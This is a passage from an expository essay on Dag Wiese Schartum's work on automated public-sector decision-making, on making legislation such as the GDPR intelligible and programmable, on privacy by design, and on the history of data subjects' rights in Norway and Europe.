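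Section 13 closely matches the mildest of Schartum's 2016 proposals, and it is not limited to fully automated decisions. However, it gives the public no say before the developers settle the rules. Section 11 lets the government issue regulations on the development, use and content of systems, the three areas he named in 2019, but the Act itself contains little about any of them. The manual check brings back the old assumption that a person considers the case, though only after the program has decided it. As for double alienation, a reader has to consult the GDPR to learn whether section 12 applies.

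The Act is not yet in force. The Ministry of Justice and Public Security's *Act on the Procedures in Public Administration* (2025) leaves the date to the government. According to Pedersen's *Ny forvaltningslov* (2026), a county governor's office told municipalities in May 2026 that the Act would take effect in 2027.

The effect of these sections will depend heavily on the regulation that is to fill them in. The ministry asked for advice on it in the autumn of 2025, and the parliamentary ombudsman (Sivilombudet) welcomed the early invitation in *Høringsinnspill forskrift om automatisert saksbehandling i forvaltningen*. The Norwegian Bar Association (Advokatforeningen) proposed in its *Innspill* (2025) that the documentation under section 13 should cover at least the legal sources, how the authority has interpreted them, how it has dealt with changes in them, and the types of facts to which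 it applies them. This is close to the written specification that Schartum's method produces. An agency that had followed his method would already have most of the material, while one in Nav's position would first have to reconstruct it.

### Law and software in parallel

In "Lovgivning og digitalisering" (Legislation and Digitalisation), published in Lov&Data in March 2025, Schartum is more reserved about automation than in 2016. He treats automation-friendliness as a matter of degree and a political choice. He argues that a digital society does not need statutes that computers can apply, because the state can also use technology to help officials find and analyse the law and the facts. He also lists areas where drafting statutes for automation won't work. Political compromises, especially in the EU, often produce texts that are hard to program. Some statutes deal with circumstances too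 individual to standardise, and others, such as the Contracts Act, depend on people dealing directly with each other.

The government's 2024 digitalisation strategy calls for developing rules and services at the same time, and Schartum takes this idea further than the government's own instructions do. Those instructions direct ministries to compare different kinds of measures before they legislate, but do not name digitalisation as one of them, and the guide to digitalisation-friendly rules is only advisory. He proposes that lawmakers and developers work in parallel, so that politicians learn during drafting which rules a system can apply, what data exist and what the solution will cost. Legislators would then decide how far to automate, and developers would no longer have to find ingenious ways to automate an unsuitable statute after Parliament has passed it. A statute could even serve as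 an order for software and take effect only when the system is ready.

When the law and the software are developed in parallel, a member of Parliament who wants to change a definition late in the process might learn that half the system depends on it, which could put pressure on the vote. Köhler-Olsen and colleagues doubt that agile development and legal method can merge, and conclude that development must give way to the law. Schartum's plan avoids part of that conflict because the law can still change while the developers are working, but it would need a rule that Parliament may reject the design with no consequence except delay.

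Schartum also extends the demand for openness from documents to working systems. He argues that if authorities have programs that apply a statute, citizens should have access to programs of equivalent quality so that they can simulate how the rules would affect them. Otherwise, he argues, the balance of power between authorities and citizens becomes problematic. He accepts that some functions will probably have to differ, for security and to control deliberate breaches of the law.

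## Data protection law that people can understand and systems can follow

A system that decides benefit claims needs information about the applicants, and data protection law regulates how an authority may collect and use it. In the 1970s, Norwegian lawyers had to work out what such a law should protect. The Oslo group's answer was the interest theory, associated mainly with Knut S. Selmer and Ragnar Dag Blekeli and their 1977 book *Data og personvern* (Data and Data Protection).

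### Interests in information about oneself

The theory treats data protection as a set of interests that people have in information about themselves. These interests can conflict. Someone who wants a correct decision needs the agency to know enough about the case, but may also want it to know as little as possible about everything else. The University of Oslo credits the theory with a large influence on both the 1978 Act and its 2000 replacement. Schartum (2010) points out in *Personvern og trafikksikkerhetsteknologi* that Norwegian lawmakers relied on lists of such interests in all their work on personal data, so the lists also affect how lawyers interpret the statutes.

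Schartum and Lee A. Bygrave devoted almost forty pages to data protection interests in the 2004 edition of their textbook, *Personvern i informasjonssamfunnet*. Three years before the third edition, Schartum (2013) taught a list of five interests in a lecture for beginners, *Personvern og personopplysningsvern*: self-determination, access and knowledge, the quality of the information and its processing, proportionate control, and user-friendly treatment.

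He placed them in a chain that starts with an ideal of human integrity, self-determination and dignity. The interests specify the ideal, claims follow from the interests, and measures meet the claims. He asked his students to apply this to applications to the state student loan fund. For example, an applicant's interest in quality supports a claim that the income figure must be correct, and the fund could meet that claim by showing the applicant the figure before it decides.

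The chain helps a lawyer identify the interests at stake, but not decide how much weight each should get. In Schartum's diagram, both society as a whole and the individual can weigh these interests. An individual may, for example, prefer a free service to more privacy.

### The Skauge committee

Schartum took part in lawmaking from October 1995, when the government appointed a committee under Arne Skauge to revise the 1978 Act. Technology had changed since 1978, and Norway had to implement the EU's 1995 data protection directive. The State Administration Database's entry *Personregisterlovutvalget* lists Schartum as an associate professor in 1995 and a professor in 1996.

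The old Act regulated registers of persons and relied heavily on licences, which the Data Inspectorate (Datatilsynet) granted in advance. Personregisterlovutvalget's *Et bedre personvern* (1997) proposed an entirely new statute covering electronic processing of personal data, whether or not the data formed a register. Fewer organisations would need a licence, and more would notify the Inspectorate and check their own compliance. The Inspectorate would inspect afterwards, and could order them to stop and fine them until they did.

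The committee also wanted to give people more rights. Organisations would have to tell people when they collected data about them. People could demand the reasons for a fully automated decision and, in some cases, have a person review it. An independent appeals board would replace the Ministry of Justice in handling complaints.

The members split evenly over whether the Inspectorate still needed a governing board once the appeals board existed, and Schartum was among those who thought it did not. Three members, Schartum, Skauge and Georg Apenes, wanted the appeals board to have seven members, two of them appointed by Parliament. The majority wanted five members, all appointed by the government.

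Parliament passed the Personal Data Act in 2000, three years after the committee delivered its draft, and supervision changed in the direction the committee had proposed. According to a University of Oslo lecture on the governance of information technology, the Inspectorate spent much of its resources on licences before 2001 and rarely checked whether the holders kept to the conditions. Afterwards it was supposed to make far more visits. The lecturer added that it was politically impossible for the Inspectorate's staff to grow as fast as its tasks. Much therefore depended on whether businesses and agencies could work out their duties on their own.

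### Rules in the order people need them

Schartum opened a conference on this problem in December 2012. Østmoen's *Sammendrag fra Personvernkonferansen 7. desember 2012, Hotell Bristol, Oslo* records him saying that legislation alone would probably not have enough effect, and that people must first learn, understand and accept the rules. His colleague Tommy Tranvik reported that organisations break data protection rules mostly because they do not know them, cannot turn them into local practice or will not spend the time and money. Tranvik also noted that they often do not read the statute and get their information elsewhere. Better drafting could help organisations turn the rules into local practice, but it would help only indirectly with people who never open the text.

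Schartum published "Designing and Formulating Data Protection Laws" in a journal of law and information technology in 2010, according to dblp's bibliography page, *Dag Wiese Schartum*. He set out what he calls a procedural approach in a later article on the GDPR, *Intelligible Data Protection Legislation* (Schartum, 2017). He argues that statutes should make clear what the people applying them must do and in what order. He separates questions about data, such as what "freely given" means, from questions about procedure, such as whether two conditions are alternatives or must both be met, or which comes first. Vague words can be useful because society changes, but he sees hardly any good reason to leave readers unsure how the parts of a law fit together.

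The GDPR's rules on consent are his main example. The definition is in Article 4, among twenty-five others. Article 6 makes consent one of several legal grounds for processing personal data, and Articles 7 and 8 add conditions. Nowhere do readers learn where to begin. Schartum sorts the fragments into four questions:

1. Which people have the power to consent?
2. Who may consent on someone else's behalf?
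3. What makes consent valid?
4. How must the controller (the organisation responsible for the processing) collect it?

He writes each answer as pseudocode and then turns the first one back into ordinary statutory prose. He says that this can be done without changing the content. For children using online services, however, his version differs from Article 8:

| Child's age | GDPR, Article 8 | Schartum's version |
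|---|---|---|
| 16 or 17 | The child can consent alone | The child can consent alone |
| 13 to 15 | A parent must give or authorise consent, unless national law sets a lower age limit | A parent must authorise the child's consent |
| Under 13 | A parent must give or authorise consent | Only a parent can consent, on the child's behalf |

The regulation lets countries set the age limit as low as 13. In a country that has chosen 13, a fourteen-year-old can consent alone, but under Schartum's text the same child needs a parent. He also takes a general age limit of 18 from Article 4, although the definition of consent there mentions no age. In a footnote he accepts that others may disagree with his readings. That a specialist can end up with a different rule shows that the original is hard to follow, but it also suggests that reordering a statute is less neutral than he claims, because whoever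 writes the steps has to decide what the fragments mean. Legislators are entitled to decide that, but a ministry or company that rewrites the rules as a guide could change them by accident.

Schartum anticipated the complaint that procedural statutes would be longer. The British project to rewrite tax law also produced more text, and its drafters thought the clarity was worth it. He would rather have people study a long, ordered text for five minutes than a short, fragmented one for twenty. That is reasonable, but the GDPR is already long. In *Struktur og språk i personvernforordningen*, a talk from the same year, he counted more than 26,000 words in its articles, nearly four times as many as in the Norwegian Act, and another 20,000 in the preamble. His later slides, *Slik kan personvernforordningen bli mer forståelig*, list wordiness first among the reasons the regulation is difficult. A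 procedural version would have to cut text as well as reorder it, and he suggests some candidates, such as long strings of examples and passages meant only for national legislators.

Detailed rules can also go out of date. At the 2012 conference, Cecilie Rønnevik of the Data Inspectorate warned that technology tends to develop faster than rules written for it, and the informatics researcher Gisle Hannemyr wanted lawmakers to regulate goals and leave the mechanisms to designers. This is a strong objection to a statute that prescribes a particular kind of encryption, but it has less force against Schartum's steps, since "find out whether this person can consent" will be a sensible first step whatever the technology.

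Unusual cases are a bigger difficulty for him. The GDPR has little on how to withdraw consent, so he suggests applying the same four sets of rules to withdrawal, "if applicable". Taken literally, this would require a fourteen-year-old who regretted signing up for a service to get a parent's permission to leave it. The right order of steps is also not always obvious. In his 2017 article, the controller settles the legal ground before the purpose, while in his later slides the purpose comes first. The later order works better, because nobody can judge whether processing is necessary without knowing what it is for. As a partial remedy, Schartum mentions that lawmakers can leave some questions half open and list the arguments that count. A procedural statute would need quite a few such provisions.

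Norway could not have used his approach on the GDPR, because the regulation applies directly and national lawmakers may not adapt even its language. In his slides, Schartum therefore gave readers a sequence of questions for working through it, starting with whether the regulation applies and ending with whether the risk to people is acceptable. He observed that the provisions covered by this sequence contain only one outright ban, on processing sensitive data such as health information, and that the ban has many exceptions. The other provisions mostly concern how to proceed, so the regulation's lack of a clear order is a greater problem.

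### From a general duty to design choices

Article 25 of the GDPR makes data protection by design a general duty, but a programmer needs something more specific. *Data Protection by Design and by Default* (Bygrave, 2017) examines the duty critically. Schartum's 2016 article "Making privacy by design operative" offers a method that starts from the legal rules and turns them into "computer routines and functions". The method is closely related to transformation, and he presented the two together at a seminar for his master's students, according to the programme from the University of Oslo (2019). For example, if a rule requires an agency to delete data it no longer needs, somebody has to decide which event ends the need, how long to wait after it, and whether a program or an employee does the deleting.

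Porcedda, who also writes about privacy by design, thinks this is difficult in practice because privacy is a human right as well as a matter of statute, and international human rights law does not translate directly into concepts that designers can use. The objection is convincing for proportionality, which requires weighing one interest against another, but less so for time limits or a person's access to their own data, which a system can handle by fixed rules.

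The Norwegian authority's 2017 guide for software developers and the organisations that buy from them instead applies the principles to each activity in the development process (Lauvset, 2019). Developers may find this easier to fit into their work, while Schartum's method makes it easier to check whether they have left out a rule. Engineers were still working on the problem ten years after his article, for example in *Data protection software engineering techniques*, a Finnish doctoral dissertation (Hjerppe, 2026).

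Schartum's 2010 report on road safety technology, written for a project commissioned by the Norwegian Public Roads Administration, illustrates what design can change. It covers three technologies. Average-speed cameras measure a car's speed over a long stretch of road. Automatic speed adaptation detects when a driver is over the limit, then gives a warning, makes the accelerator harder to press or blocks further acceleration. Driving recorders store the car's movements and the driver's use of the controls.

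Schartum does not treat surveillance as wrong in itself. Monitoring drivers can help enforce democratically adopted speed limits, and the European Convention on Human Rights permits interference with private life that is provided for by law and necessary for aims such as protecting health. He asks how much surveillance is too much, and compares the technologies by how far they identify people, how much they leave the driver to decide, and how much they record.

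With the technology of 2010, he found the cameras the most intrusive. Speed adaptation and especially recorders could become much more intrusive, depending on how people built and used them. He compared the worst-case use of all three with police methods for secretly tracking suspects or reading their data, which investigators could use only for crimes above a five-year sentencing threshold. He admitted that the comparison was probably controversial. It rests on assumptions about future use, which he made deliberately because an analysis limited to existing equipment would soon have been worthless.

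For speed adaptation and recorders, he also found that designers could choose versions with negligible harm to privacy. A unit in the car could even limit speed without processing any personal data, by comparing the speed with the local limit, stiffening the accelerator and storing nothing. Another unit could do the same but send each incident to the authorities with the car's position. Drivers would notice little difference between the two, but only the second would create a record of where they had been. Designers of a camera system have less choice, because the system must recognise the same car at both ends of the stretch, including cars whose drivers obey the limit.

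Schartum concludes that privacy and road safety need hardly conflict. That holds for data, but his list of interests also includes self-determination. A unit that blocks the accelerator may store no data and still take a decision away from the driver, so removing all the personal data does not necessarily deal with every objection.

### The GDPR textbook and automated decisions

In the December 2019 preface to his GDPR textbook, *Personvernforordningen*, Schartum writes that many parts of the regulation are hard to understand and that its interpretation is often uncertain. He had struggled to explain it without misleading simplifications and to keep its language, which he considers far from what Norwegian lawyers call plain language, out of his own writing. He set out to explain the provisions in relation to each other rather than one by one. The book first introduces the people and organisations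 involved and their duties, then the conditions for lawful processing, and then the rights of data subjects, the people whose data is processed.

One section deals with the wholly automated decisions covered by Article 22 of the GDPR. The article gives people a "right" not to be subject to them, with exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. If this is a right in the ordinary sense, it helps Ida only if she objects, but if it is a ban, the agency needs an exception before it runs the program, whether or not she knows about the article.

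The textbook presents Article 22 as *protection against* automated decisions and profiling, and covers it separately from correction, deletion and the other rights before discussing the exceptions. Schartum was more explicit in 2024, when he left Article 22 out of a table of rights because interpreters had read it as something other than a right. For public agencies, the most important exception is for decisions authorised by law. It lets Parliament permit automation but requires it to provide safeguards. The Skauge committee had proposed two such safeguards in 1997, giving reasons for decisions and having a person review them.

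### Fifty years of data subjects' rights

Schartum's review in Lov & Data (2024) follows these rights from the first proposals to the GDPR. He starts with John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, who proposed a "Computer Bill of Rights" in 1966. McCarthy wanted people to be able to see their files, keep some information out of them and restrict who could read them. A British bill of 1969 would have required most operators of databanks to send people a printout within two months of first recording their names, but it failed in Parliament. In 1970 the German state of Hesse passed a data protection law that gave people the right to demand corrections but not to see their own data.

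Sweden's Data Act of 1973 was the first national data protection law. People could inspect their data once a year, but nobody had to tell them that a register existed, so they might first have to search the supervisory authority's list. Schartum does not think the legislators were hostile to individual rights. Very few people in the 1970s had any experience of computers, so it was natural to leave most of the protection to the authority.

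Later major reforms each added rights. The 1995 directive introduced consent, a right to object and the rule on automated decisions. The GDPR added a right to have the processing of one's data restricted, for instance while their accuracy is disputed, and a right to move them to another provider. But Schartum doesn't describe progress on every point. Under the Swedish Act, an organisation with reason to suspect an error had to investigate it properly, and anyone who had reported one was entitled to help from a named contact. The GDPR has no express duty to investigate before refusing a request. He thinks the principle of fairness probably implies such a duty, but calls this uncertain.

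He finds a similar change in the demand for clear language. McCarthy wanted the rules on access to be clear and well publicised. The GDPR requires controllers to communicate clearly with data subjects but does not require the regulation itself to be clear.

Schartum also asks what these rights let people do. A person who refuses consent decides the outcome, at least where the controller has no other legal ground, but the controller is the first to judge a request for deletion or correction. He writes that people who can handle the legal complexity may benefit greatly from the rights, while others will be unsure what they are entitled to. He describes the current rights as closer to a list than to a coherent system.

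Schartum's answer is partly technical. In 2022 the Norwegian Privacy Commission, which he served on, proposed a digital platform where people could see their rights in one place and get help using them. For this to work, people would need direct access to most of the data about themselves, without having to ask each controller. Schartum thinks such access could become the new "Magna Carta" of data protection. He also thinks rights would have far more effect with software for making and deciding claims than as statutory text alone. The platform would help people who now give up because they don't know whom to ask. It would also attract attackers, because anyone who logged in as another person could see most of that person's data in one place.
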